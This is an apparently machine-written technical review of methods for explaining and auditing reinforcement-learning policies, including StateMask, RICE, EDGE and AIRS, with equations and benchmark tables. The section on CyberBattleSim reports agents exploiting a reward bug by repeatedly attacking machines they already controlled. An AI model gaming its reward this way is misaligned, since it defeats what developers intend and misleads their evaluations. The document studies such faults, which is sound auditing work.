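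Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, argue that single decisions often matter little by themselves, so they rank groups of states. They run the policy with either a few or most of its decisions replaced, and look for states that tend to occur together in the sets that led to unusually good or bad results. Their method beat the single-state ranking in the Atari games Bowling and Krull, but results elsewhere were mixed. They recommend trying several methods on each policy. Neither follow-up tested its rankings with people.

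Fault localisation has since spread to language-model agents. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) applies it to teams of agents by rerunning a failed task and comparing the runs. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) uses an Ochiai-style score to find suspicious actions.

Researchers have also looked for tests that work on more than one policy. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) ran candidate tests on 15 strong policies and kept those that many policies failed but at least one passed. They required a pass because a test that no policy can pass doesn't measure a policy's quality. They then ran the tests on 20 other policies in four small Atari-style games. The new policies failed tests chosen because one policy had failed them between 24% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. Choosing tests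 with 15 policies raised these rates by about 5 to 17 percentage points. An auditor who retrains a policy can therefore reuse old tests, but the new policy won't necessarily fail the ones that the old policy failed.

Formal guarantees remain hard to obtain for realistic systems. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) find that most methods still assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and that the number of states a proof must consider grows rapidly as it covers more steps. Some newer tools map the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. On one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact tool took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling tool covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. These tools examine one decision at a time, so they would miss a series of individually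 acceptable moves that ends in a fall.

Other work needs no hand-built model but gives weaker assurances. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses statistical bounds, labels the states that fall between them "tentatively unsafe", and trains the agent further on those states. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on the agent's training logs to predict how a run would unfold from a given starting set-up, then uses the predictions to choose which set-ups to try in the simulator. With the same simulator budget, its best combinations found 29% more new failures than the strongest alternatives in parking tasks, 22% more in humanoid control and 79% more in driving. The predictions have no bounds, so a low failure score doesn't mean that a set-up is safe.

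Training logs also go out of date as the agent improves. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged parking set-ups with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. An auditor who relied on the old labels would have overestimated the failure rate and missed 20 set-ups where the finished agent failed.

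## A trained network that scores every time step

The fault-localisation ranking can't help a monitor when the robot reaches an unfamiliar state. A trained network can score any state in a fraction of a second, but someone has to train it first, and its scores are most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar states.

### EDGE's weights for time steps

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is an early method that learns from logs alone, without needing the policy's network or Q-values. It fits a statistical model that predicts a run's final reward from its states and actions, then measures how much weight the prediction gives to each step.

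The model first uses a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before, to turn each step into a list of numbers. A smaller network condenses the run into another list. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then combines the two kinds of list into one number per step. It takes account of similarities between steps and between whole runs. Finally, the model adds up these numbers with a weight for each step:

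$$y_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,F_{i,t}+\varepsilon$$

Here $y_i$ is the final reward of run $i$, $F_{i,t}$ is the number for step $t$ of that run, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The weight $w_t$ serves as the importance of step $t$. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model uses similar sums to predict the outcome.

The weights are the same for every run, so if $w_{37}$ is the largest, step 37 always ranks first, whatever the agent was doing at the time. This can work in a game where most runs proceed at a similar pace. But if the parcel robot reaches the landing at step 12 on one delivery and step 90 on another, no single set of weights can be right for both. A model built for 200-step runs, like those for the three main games, also has no weights for the last 100 steps of the robot's 300-step log.

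Guo and colleagues suggest two ways to adapt the explanation to a particular run. One is to find steps in the run that correlate strongly with the highest-weighted ones. The other is to replace the fixed weights with weights that a small network computes from the run. The supplement to *EDGE* reports slightly lower fidelity for this second version. This version also needs the complete run, so it can't help a monitor who has to decide before the next action.

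### Does EDGE need a new model for each run?

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method and criticises EDGE for needing a separate model for every new run. If this were right, EDGE would not be an amortised method.

The evidence in *EDGE* contradicts them, and the method's fixed weights are a much better reason to doubt it. For each of the three main games, Guo and colleagues trained one model on between 21,500 and 31,900 runs and tested it on about 2,000 others. It predicted the winner in at least 99.2% of the new runs, and each explanation took 0.002 seconds or less. In another experiment, they found the 30 steps that were most often important across 2,000 winning runs, then made the agent act randomly at those steps in new games, which lowered its win rate in Pong by 65 percentage points. The supplement to *StateMask* itself describes EDGE's explanation time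 as negligible, which could hardly be true if each run needed a new model.

### How StateMask trains its mask

StateMask scores states instead of positions in a run. It adds a mask network that acts as a second agent alongside the policy. At each step, the policy picks an action and the mask network outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 0, the policy's action goes ahead, and if it is 1, the program substitutes a different action chosen at random.

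The mask learns by reinforcement learning, with the original policy fixed and treated as part of the environment. If $\eta_0$ is the policy's normal expected return and $\eta_\theta$ is its expected return with a mask whose parameters are $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;|\eta_\theta-\eta_0|$$

In the parcel robot's open hall, replacing "straight on" with a random turn loses 0.25 points on average. The same replacement loses 34 points on the landing and 30 at the fork. A well-trained mask would therefore randomise often in the hall and rarely in the other two places. A state's importance score is the probability that the mask keeps the policy's action there.

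A team can train a mask without the policy's weights or Q-values, as long as it can query the policy and run it in a simulator. The mask learns from falls in the simulator, so errors in the robot's Q-values can't distort its scores. But the scores depend on the replacement action, just as they depend on the default action in fault localisation.

#### Keeping the return from drifting

A mask that always outputs 0 achieves the aim because it leaves the return unchanged, but it explains nothing. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the mask to randomise a minimum share of steps. In practice, they add a bonus to the training objective for randomising steps.

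The absolute value in the aim causes another problem. The obvious approach is to raise the masked return when it is below $\eta_0$ and lower it when it is above, but training could then swing back and forth without settling. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues look for updates that satisfy

$$\eta_{\text{old}}\;\le\;\eta_{\text{new}}\;\le\;2\eta_0-\eta_{\text{old}}$$

If the robot's return is normally 10 and is currently 7 with the mask, the next version's return must be between 7 and 13, so it can't differ from 10 by more than 3.

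The program can't know the new return before running the new mask, so it estimates it from runs it already has. This estimate, $L$, is called a surrogate objective, and is reliable only if the mask changes slightly. Each update maximises $L$ subject to

$$L\le 2\eta_0-\eta_{\text{old}}-\delta,\qquad \mathbb E[a^e]\ge c,\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}]\le\delta$$

Here $a^e$ is the mask's output, $c$ is the minimum share of randomised steps, KL measures how far the mask's probabilities have moved, and $\delta$ is a small margin.

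Before training, the program runs the unmasked policy 500 times to estimate $\eta_0$. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy with the current mask, recording the states, mask outputs and rewards.
2. Estimate how much better or worse each mask output turned out than expected.
3. Make the better outputs more likely, with a cap on the size of the change and the bonus for randomising.
4. Adjust a penalty $\lambda$, which starts at 0 and grows when the estimated return exceeds its limit. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, step 3 reverses direction and lowers the return.

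The guarantee has limits. If the masked return has already risen to 14, the condition requires a new return of at least 14 and at most 6, which is impossible, so only the penalty can bring the return back down. The working algorithm also only approximates the conditions in the proof. Still, Cheng and colleagues report that the difference in return shrank steadily during training in all ten of their test games.

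Cheng and colleagues set the bonus for randomising to zero in five of the ten games. Nothing in the working objective then rewarded randomising, so a mask that always output 0 would have been a perfect solution. The scores probably still made sense because an untrained mask randomises many steps, and training discourages this most strongly where it does the most harm. In the two games where they varied the bonus, fidelity changed little. But an individual score is hard to interpret, since a score of 0.6 could mean that the state is moderately important or that training stopped early.

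### The fidelity test

To check such scores, Guo and colleagues devised a test that Cheng and colleagues also use. It takes the highest-scoring steps in a recorded run, such as the top 10%, and finds the longest unbroken stretch among them. The program replays the run up to that stretch, takes random actions throughout it, and then lets the policy finish. If the stretch has $l$ steps out of $L$ and the reward changes by $d$, out of a largest possible change of $d_{\max}$, the fidelity score is

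$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}-\log\frac{l}{L}$$

A higher score is better, except in the original version in *EDGE*, which has the opposite sign. If random actions over a 10-step stretch of a 200-step run change the reward by half the maximum, the score is $\log(0.5/0.05)$, or about 2.3.

The second term stops a method from doing well by selecting a long stretch, but it also favours methods whose top steps are scattered. If the longest stretch were one step, changing the reward by only 5% of the maximum would give the same 2.3.

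The test can also miss the step that matters because it uses only the longest stretch. If the parcel robot's top steps are the landing and, by mistake, six consecutive steps in the hall, the test randomises only the hall steps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that using several stretches could improve the test.

The test also suits StateMask particularly well because it measures the effects of random actions, which the mask is trained on. The test is a fair check that the mask has learned its task, but weaker evidence that the scores would help with other kinds of fault.

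### Results in ten games

The ten games ranged from CartPole to StarCraft II, a complex strategy game. The masked policy's return differed from the original policy's by 5.17% on average, ranging from 0.00% in CartPole to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. These figures alone don't show that the scores are good, since a mask that never intervened would produce no difference in any game.

On the fidelity test, StateMask beat three alternatives: the agent's estimate of a state's value, the "lazy gap" (the best Q-value minus the average), and EDGE. It did so in every game, whether the test used the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps. It also did best on weaker agents in the four games where Cheng and colleagues tested them.

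Cheng and colleagues attribute the state-value method to HIGHLIGHTS and to Huang and colleagues, but both use gaps between Q-values. State value is a weak substitute for those gaps, because a state can have a high value even when nothing the agent does there matters. The lazy gap is much closer to Huang and colleagues' measure. None of the alternatives uses the HIGHLIGHTS formula.

In another experiment, the agent had to take random actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table shows how far the agent's win rate fell, in percentage points.

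| Game | EDGE | State value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10.5 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| Breakthrough | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask has a very large lead in Breakthrough, a board game, but almost no lead over the lazy gap in Kick-And-Defend, a simulated football penalty. Its lead also shrinks in several games when the attack covers more steps. When the attack covers 30% of steps, all four methods cut the StarCraft II win rate by 97 points. The choice of method therefore matters most to an auditor who can examine only a few steps.

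Some individual explanations are also informative. In one StarCraft II win, the network gave high scores to the early construction steps and low scores to the final assault. The opponent's army had already collapsed by then, and the agent's units attack automatically, so its last actions hardly mattered. A person watching the video could easily have mistaken the assault for the turning point.

#### Retraining from the important steps

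If the scores find the decisions that lose games, retraining the policy from those points should help. Cheng and colleagues replayed runs up to the critical steps and continued training from there. Well-trained agents' win rates rose by 0.47 to 2.47 percentage points in the six win-or-lose games they tried. These gains were small, but larger than those from the other methods.

Weaker agents improved much more, by 69 points in Breakthrough and 37.6 in Connect 4. But retraining from steps chosen by the other three methods raised the Breakthrough win rate by 65.8 to 68.8 points, so most of that gain probably came from the extra training. Cheng and colleagues did not compare these results with retraining from random steps, a comparison that would have shown how much the scores contributed.

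#### What people preferred

In the user study, 41 people watched Kick-And-Defend videos in which different methods had marked the critical steps, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask's explanation was the choice of 71% for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps users understand a policy better than the other methods do.

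The study measured participants' preferences but didn't test their understanding by asking them to predict the agent's behaviour, find a fault or decide whether to use the policy. Matching intuition can even be a bad sign, because an auditor most needs help with policies that don't work the way she expects.

An earlier study in the supplement to *EDGE* included both kinds of question. Of 30 participants, 21 said that marking critical steps was more helpful than highlighting parts of each observation for understanding why an agent won or lost. But when asked to identify the better-trained of two agents, 11 of 15 succeeded with EDGE and 10 of 15 with the highlights.

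### When training pays for itself

Training a mask saves time once the number of runs exceeds the training time divided by the time saved per run, according to the break-even formula in the opening section. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed StateMask's training on eight tasks. It took 1,579 seconds for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot; 15,393 seconds for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and 109,802 seconds, or more than 30 hours, for a driving task.

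Backward HXP's times of 10 and 370 seconds per run are examples of how long a fresh explanation takes. Scoring a run with a trained mask takes so much less time that the table leaves it out.

| Training time | Runs to break even at 10 seconds each | Runs to break even at 370 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes (HalfCheetah) | 158 | 5 |
| 4.3 hours (Hopper) | 1,540 | 42 |
| 30.5 hours (driving) | 10,981 | 297 |

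These times come from different tasks and computers, so they give only orders of magnitude. Training a mask wouldn't save time for an auditor with one crash to explain, but a fleet of ten parcel robots that each take five minutes per run would complete 1,540 runs in about 13 hours.

The result changes if the fresh scores come from repeated simulation. Suppose someone tries a random action 100 times at each step of the robot's 300-step log and simulates the rest of the run each time. With an average of 150 steps remaining, this takes about 4.5 million simulated steps. The driving mask was trained on 2.4 million, so by this measure, training a mask would take less simulation than scoring one log.

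At the other extreme, if the agent already has a Q-network, computing an action gap is about as fast as running a mask. Training a mask then never saves time, so only better scores could justify it. EDGE, by contrast, needs tens of thousands of recorded runs. Its 100 passes through the training data would take about 12 hours at the time per pass that Guo and colleagues report for Pong.

A mask can also help someone monitoring the robot, because it uses only the current state and can produce a score before the robot acts. But they would have to set the alarm threshold by experiment, since a score of 0.9 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points or a fixed probability of failure. They would also have to recheck the threshold whenever the policy changed, because the scores describe the policy that the mask trained with. None of these papers tested a mask as a live alarm.

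### Two chances, either of which is enough

A mask can also give misleading scores when a policy has a backup way to succeed. Suppose the parcel robot passes two buttons on its way to a gate. Either one opens the gate, and the policy presses both. The run returns 10 if the gate opens and 0 if it doesn't, and a random action never presses a button.

| First button | Second button | Return | Steps randomised |
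|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's action | Policy's action | 10 | 0 |
| Policy's action | Random | 10 | 1 |
| Random | Policy's action | 10 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 2 |

With a small bonus for randomising, the best mask keeps one press and randomises the other. One step then looks essential and the other worthless, although they do the same job. Which one scores high depends on chance during training, so two masks trained on the same policy could rank the two steps in opposite orders.

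The result can be worse if the robot's state records whether the gate is open and random actions occasionally press a button. The mask can then randomise the first step and keep the policy's action at the second only if the gate is still shut. In a log of the unmasked robot, the first press has already opened the gate by the time the robot reaches the second button. Both steps therefore score low, and the auditor sees no sign that opening the gate depended on either.

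Action gaps have the same weakness. Skipping the first button does not reduce the return because the policy will press the second, and nor does skipping the second once the gate is open. To find a backup, an auditor has to randomise steps together as well as separately. Levin and Chockler's set-based rankings are closer to this than any single-step score.

### Steps that cancel each other out

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method. Good and bad decisions in the same run can offset each other, so the mask identifies neither. Suppose the parcel robot makes a poor turn at the glass door and a good one at a junction. On average, a random action would gain 4 points at the door and lose 4 at the junction. Randomising both leaves the expected return unchanged and earns the bonus twice, so both decisions look unimportant and the auditor misses them.

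This can also happen across runs, because the objective compares average returns. A mask could turn some failures into successes and an equal number of successes into failures without changing the average. In StarCraft II, for example, the mask may have changed individual games even though the difference was only 0.40%.

### RICE and the states where random actions help

*RICE* simplifies the training. Instead of holding the return steady, Cheng and colleagues simply maximise the masked return, with a small extra reward $\alpha$ each time the mask randomises:

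$$R'_t=R_t+\alpha\,a^m_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the normal reward and $a^m_t$ is the mask's output, 0 or 1. A standard training algorithm can handle this without the constraints or the changing penalty. This simplification cut training time by about 17% on average, with similar fidelity on the eight tasks.

The simplification assumes that in every state, a random action is on average no better than following the policy. If so, masking can't raise the return above its normal level, so maximising the masked return also brings it as close as possible to that level. Cheng and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because a trained policy should perform much better than a random one. That should be true overall, but the policy may still do worse than a random action in some states, and those are the states an auditor is looking for.

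A parcel robot that always turns right on the landing would do better with a random action there. StateMask's original objective discourages the mask from randomising this fatal turn, because doing so would raise the return above normal, so the turn scores high. Under the simpler objective in *RICE*, the mask randomises the turn because this improves the return, so the most dangerous decision in the building scores low. The *RICE* objective does help with the offsetting example, where the good turn at the junction now scores high, but the poor turn at the glass door still doesn't.

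The same research group had already found evidence of this problem. The supplement to *StateMask* tests a nearly identical design on weaker agents in four games and reports poor fidelity. In Breakthrough, the masked return under that design differed from the original by 28.57%, compared with 12.89% for StateMask. The supplement explains that such a mask may randomise the steps that made the agent lose. The agents in *RICE* were also imperfect, yet fidelity remained good, perhaps because they were better than random in almost every state they visited.

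#### A better test of retraining

*RICE* also includes the comparison with random steps that *StateMask* lacked. Its retraining method starts some runs from the highest-scoring state of a recorded run and others from the normal beginning, and gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues compared this method with ordinary further training, StateMask's method of starting only from critical states, and a version of the new method that started from random visited states.

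| Task | Before | Ordinary training | Critical states only | Mixed starts, random states | Mixed starts, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Evading a malware detector, % | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

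The last two columns differ only in how the method chose the states, so comparing them isolates the value of the scores. Critical states did better than random ones in all four simulated-robot tasks, which is stronger evidence for the scores than anything in *StateMask*. The differences were small, though. In Hopper, the final reward was 3,664 with critical states and 3,649 with random ones. States chosen by AIRS, a related scoring method, did slightly worse than those chosen by the mask in all four tasks.

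Retraining the agent only from critical states made it worse at driving and network defence. A separate malware experiment suggests that this is because the agent learns to handle the states the mask picked out without getting much better at the whole task. After the same kind of retraining, the malware agent evaded the detector 50.8% of the time when it started from critical states, but only 36.2% from a normal start. A team that repairs a policy at its highest-scoring steps should therefore also test it on complete runs.

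In one driving example, which is closer to an auditor's work, the car collided with another vehicle, and the mask gave the highest score to an earlier moment, when the car crossed two lanes into the other vehicle's path. After retraining, the car took a different route and avoided the collision. The mask's score for a state doesn't depend on how the run ends, so it can mark a point where the policy usually chooses well but failed this time, though it is less likely to mark one where the policy always chooses badly.

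### Masks for several agents

In games with several agents, StateMask trains a separate mask for each agent and holds the other policies fixed. This can miss cases where one agent's behaviour backs up another's. If two parcel robots meet on the landing and both always give way, randomising either one alone is harmless because the other still stops. Each mask can then mark giving way as unimportant, although the robots may collide if neither gives way. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends mask training to teams of agents that share information about masked states while they learn. Sharing could reveal such a backup only if training also randomised both robots in the same run.

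## Two reward bugs found in a network-security simulator

In *AIRS*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) used importance scores to examine agents trained in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks. They reported two bugs in the function that calculates the agents' rewards, and Microsoft's developers acknowledged both.

### The simulated break-in

In CyberBattleSim, the agent plays an attacker who has broken into one machine and tries to take over others, according to Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021). It can run a local attack on a machine it controls, for example to extract passwords. It can also attack another machine remotely or connect to one with stolen credentials. The agent can't see the whole network at first and has to discover it. The simulator represents each vulnerability as a rule with a probability of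 success and an outcome, such as a leaked password, and doesn't run real exploits.

Microsoft describes the reward as the value of a machine, so a database server is worth more than a test machine. Yu and colleagues used two networks. In the chain network, the agent can reach each machine only from the one before it. The agent earns 100 points for each new machine and 5,000 for taking over the whole network. In the random network, the connections and vulnerabilities are random, and each machine is worth between 10 and 100 points.

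### How AIRS scores a step

Like EDGE, AIRS learns only from recorded runs, by predicting their final reward. It calculates new step weights for each run, whereas EDGE's standard version uses one fixed set for all runs.

A recurrent network first turns each state into a list of numbers, $x_t$, that also reflects the earlier states. One small network, $g$, condenses this list into a single number, and another, $\theta$, produces a weight. The predicted reward is

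$$r=\sum_t \theta(x_t)\,g(x_t)+b$$

where $b$ is a constant. The importance score of step $t$ is the size of its weight, $|\theta(x_t)|$, ignoring the sign.

This score can differ from the step's contribution to the prediction. A step with a weight of 5 and a $g$ of 0.1 has a higher score than one with a weight of 2 and a $g$ of 3, but it contributes only 0.5, compared with 6 for the second step. AIRS also learns only from associations, whereas a mask network learns by changing the agent's actions. If parcel robots with weak batteries tend to pass the charging room and also deliver late, passing the charging room could score high even if it causes no delay.

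AIRS then discards half of each run. It measures how strongly the state at each time step correlates with the final reward across the recorded runs, keeps the unbroken stretch with the highest correlation, and scores every other step zero. This is intended to remove states that come up in most runs whatever the result. But the published algorithm applies the same stretch to every new run, which partly brings back the fixed positions that AIRS was meant to avoid. If that stretch covers steps 76 to 225 of a 300-step log, a fatal turn at step 40 scores zero.

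### A small lead over random choice

To measure fidelity, Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's action at the highest-scoring step with a random action and recorded how much the reward changed, in either direction. They divided this by the change from replacing the action at a randomly chosen step, so a result of 1 means the method did no better than chance. In tasks with long runs, they replaced the actions in a stretch of 5% of the steps instead of at a single step.

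AIRS had the best result in all five environments: the two networks, driving, cryptocurrency mining and disguising malware. However, its lead on the random network was small.

| Method | Average change in reward | Relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|
| AIRS | 1,539 | 1.07 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 1,491 | 1.03 |
| Attention | 1,487 | 1.03 |
| Random choice | 1,444 | 1.00 |
| Huang and colleagues' critical states | 1,421 | 0.98 |
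| Vanilla gradient | 1,395 | 0.97 |
| Linear regression | 1,395 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradient | 1,393 | 0.96 |
| Smooth gradient | 1,346 | 0.93 |

The attention method uses the weights a network learns to place on the steps, and the gradient methods measure how much the predicted reward changes when each state is altered slightly. Five of the seven alternatives did worse than choosing a step at random.

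Yu and colleagues concede that AIRS's relative lead is marginal but add that its change in reward is "much higher" than the others'. Both measures give the same result in different units, because the last column is the middle one divided by 1,444. AIRS beat HIGHLIGHTS by about 3% on either measure.

All the methods used the filter, and in the mining task every method's fidelity dropped quickly without it. Fidelity also fell as the researchers replaced more steps. With six steps replaced in the mining task, or 30% of steps in the driving task, every method including AIRS did worse than random choice. Yu and colleagues suggest that many random actions in a row end a run early wherever they occur. An auditor should therefore use AIRS to find one step or a short stretch, but should not rely on its ranking of the rest of the run.

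### Whether the same runs give the same explanation

Auditors also need stable explanations. If two people train AIRS on the same logs and it highlights step 20 for one and step 60 for the other, neither can confidently put the result in a report.

AIRS has a training penalty meant to give similar runs similar explanations. If $f(X)$ is the predicted reward for a run with the encoded states $X$, and $J_g(X)$ describes how the outputs of $g$ respond to small changes in those states, the penalty is

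$$\big\|\nabla_X f(X)-\theta(X)^\top J_g(X)\big\|$$

A small change in a state can alter the prediction through $g$ or through the weights. The penalty subtracts the effect through $g$, leaving only the effect through the weights, so it discourages weights that shift when the states barely change.

The stability test measured how much the scores vary when the program starts from different random numbers. Yu and colleagues ran each method ten times and averaged the differences between the sets of scores. Among the methods that train a model, linear regression was the most stable, followed by AIRS and attention. The integrated and smooth gradient methods were the least stable, especially on long runs.

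The scores from HIGHLIGHTS and from Huang and colleagues' measure did not vary at all, because both come from a fixed Q-network. They can still be inaccurate, though. For the parcel robot that has never fallen, the score for the landing would be too low every time.

The test can also miss changes that matter to an auditor. Suppose two steps score 0.50 and 0.49 after one training run, and 0.49 and 0.50 after another. The average difference is tiny, but the top step has changed. Yu and colleagues describe dividing the differences by the length of the run, but they don't mention putting the methods' scores on a common scale. If they did not, a method with small scores would look more stable than it is. An auditor could more usefully train AIRS ten times and count how often the same step scores highest, which would take about 71 minutes for the random network.

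### What 500 explanations cost

The table shows the time in seconds to explain 500 runs. In the last column, the program replays each run many times and tries a random action at every step.

| Task | Training AIRS | Explaining with AIRS | HIGHLIGHTS | Trying every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain network | 174 | 20 | 390 | 7,690 |
| Random network | 424 | 25 | 799 | 13,525 |
| Driving | 765 | 26 | 1,054 | 512,176 |

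On the random network, AIRS saves enough time to make up for its training after about 16 runs compared with trying every step, and after about 274 compared with HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS takes surprisingly long, about 1.6 seconds for a run of around 100 steps. Yu and colleagues explain that the program has to calculate values for every state in the run. A Q-network could process those states together, so a faster program might remove much of AIRS's advantage.

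### A run that stopped making progress

Some scores were what the researchers expected. In one run on the random network, the last two steps scored highest, which made sense because taking over the whole network brings a large bonus.

In another run, a step in the middle scored highest. Yu and colleagues replayed the run up to that step, replaced the agent's next action with a random one and let the policy continue. The original run had failed, but this time the agent took over the entire network.

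This was odd, because a trained policy should usually do better than a random action. When the researchers examined the original run, they saw that the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled instead of looking for new ones. Anyone who knew the simulation's purpose could see that this was pointless, but the importance score did not indicate that, or even whether the agent's action was good or bad.

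The mining task shows why the direction has to be checked separately. Yu and colleagues took the five states that AIRS selected most often and replaced the agent's action in each with a different, randomly chosen one. The average reward rose for two of the states and fell for the other three.

Yu and colleagues traced the agent's repeated attacks to two problems in how the simulator calculated rewards. A fault in the policy alone could also have produced such attacks. The same puzzling behaviour led to the discovery of both bugs, so there wasn't a separate set of suspicious scores for each.

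#### No cost for wasted time

The total reward included no penalty for time, so an agent lost nothing by spending dozens of steps on attacks that failed or achieved nothing. But Microsoft notes that in the real world, the many failed actions of an agent acting at random would quickly set off alarms. Microsoft also used the number of steps an agent needed as one of its two measures of performance.

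Still, Microsoft's description of the reward mentions only the value of machines, so leaving out a time penalty may have been a design choice. Yu and colleagues suspected it was an oversight, and their patch penalized the agent for every action.

#### Points for attacking captured machines

The reward function also gave points for attacks between two machines the agent already owned. This is harder to defend as a design choice, because the agent gains nothing of value by attacking a machine it already owns.

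Suppose each repeat attack earns 10 points and 60 steps remain, so repeating the attack is worth 600 points. If searching for new machines has a 10% chance of earning the 5,000-point bonus and otherwise earns nothing, it is worth 500 points on average. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore keep attacking its own machines. The patch for this bug removed the points for such attacks.

A mistake like this can also distort other agents' rewards. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher et al., 2023) adds a learning defender whose reward is based on the negative of the attacker's latest reward. If the attacker earns points for attacking a machine it already owns, the defender loses points even though the network is no worse off.

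### What the fixes changed

Yu and colleagues trained new agents with the same settings under each version of the reward and tested them over 500 runs. They compared success rates, which is fairer than comparing rewards, because the patches changed what the rewards meant.

| Reward function | Success, chain network | Success, random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
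| Repeat rewards removed | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both changes | 99.7% | 92.5% |

Either change almost eliminated failures on the chain network. On the random network, adding the time penalty raised the success rate by 11.6 percentage points, while removing the repeat rewards lowered it by two points. That drop could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference between two rates near 80% is about 2.5 points with 500 runs each.

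These results don't fit the simple arithmetic above, in which removing the repeat rewards would solve the problem and a small time penalty would not. A one-point penalty per step would lower the value of both choices by 60 points if both used all the remaining time, so the agent would still prefer to repeat its attack. Yu and colleagues suggest that removing the repeat rewards alone left too few rewards for the agent to learn from. The time penalty may have helped partly by giving the agent feedback at every step.

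They did not report how often the retrained agents still attacked captured machines, which would have tested their explanation more directly. They also did not report results from several training runs per version, so some of the improvement may be due to luck in training. But the gains from adding the time penalty are large enough on both networks that they are probably at least partly real.

Microsoft labelled both reports "enhancement". That label fits the missing time cost but understates the problem of awarding points for attacking captured machines. C-CyberBattleSim, a separate extension of the simulator, penalises the cost of an exploit and invalid actions such as scanning a machine twice, though there is no evidence that the AIRS reports prompted these penalties.

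### Would they have found the bugs without the scores?

Reward mistakes are easy to miss because an agent can earn a high reward without doing what its developers want. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a network-defence policy that locks every account. Of the 66 papers they reviewed that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, 17 modelled the problem incorrectly and another six had minor modelling errors, though most of these errors concerned states and transitions, not rewards. The original CyberBattleSim agents succeeded in more than 80% of runs, so their overall results gave little sign of a problem.

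AIRS pointed Yu and colleagues to one step in one run, and they used their knowledge of the task to work out what had gone wrong. They sensibly tested that step in the simulator before looking for a cause, but they did not report replacing actions at other steps in the same run. On the random network, changing a randomly chosen step altered the reward by 94% as much, on average, as changing the one AIRS selected. A random action elsewhere in the loop might have freed the agent just as well.

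Simpler methods might also have found the problem. At the original success rates, 500 runs would include roughly 50 failures on the chain network and 100 on the random one. Watching a few of these might have revealed the repeated attacks. A short program could have flagged every run in which the agent kept earning points without capturing or discovering anything. Trying a random action at every step of one failed run would have taken about 27 seconds on the random network, much less time than training AIRS.

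A developer could also have found the repeat rewards by reading the code and checking what happens when the attacker already owns the target. Auditors of other systems may not be able to do this, since McFadden and colleagues found that ten of the 66 papers did not fully specify their reward function.

Yu and colleagues did not compare AIRS with any of these approaches for finding bugs. They planned to study later how useful it is to other people. They don't report how many runs they examined before finding the revealing one, so it's unclear how much time, if any, the scores saved.

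## Feature influence learned in advance, and what happens when the policy changes

AIRS can identify a step in a run, but it doesn't show what the agent was responding to there. Feature attribution divides the credit for a decision among the features the agent observes at that step, such as the parcel robot's position and heading. One way to do this is with Shapley values, which come from game theory, and a network can learn in advance to produce them for any state. But the network learns from one policy and the states that policy visits, so its output can be wrong once either changes.

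### Dividing the credit between two features

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car that passes two junctions on its way to a destination. Each junction has a sign, and the two features are the sign's direction and distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the car turns left.

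We can divide the credit for the right turn at the first junction by hiding both features and revealing them one at a time. With both hidden, the car could be at either junction, so the probability of a right turn is 0.5. Whichever feature we reveal first, direction or distance, identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1, so it gets all the credit and the other gets none.

| Order | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
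|---|---|---|
| Direction first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance first | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. For $n$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(B\cup\{i\})-v(B)\big]$$

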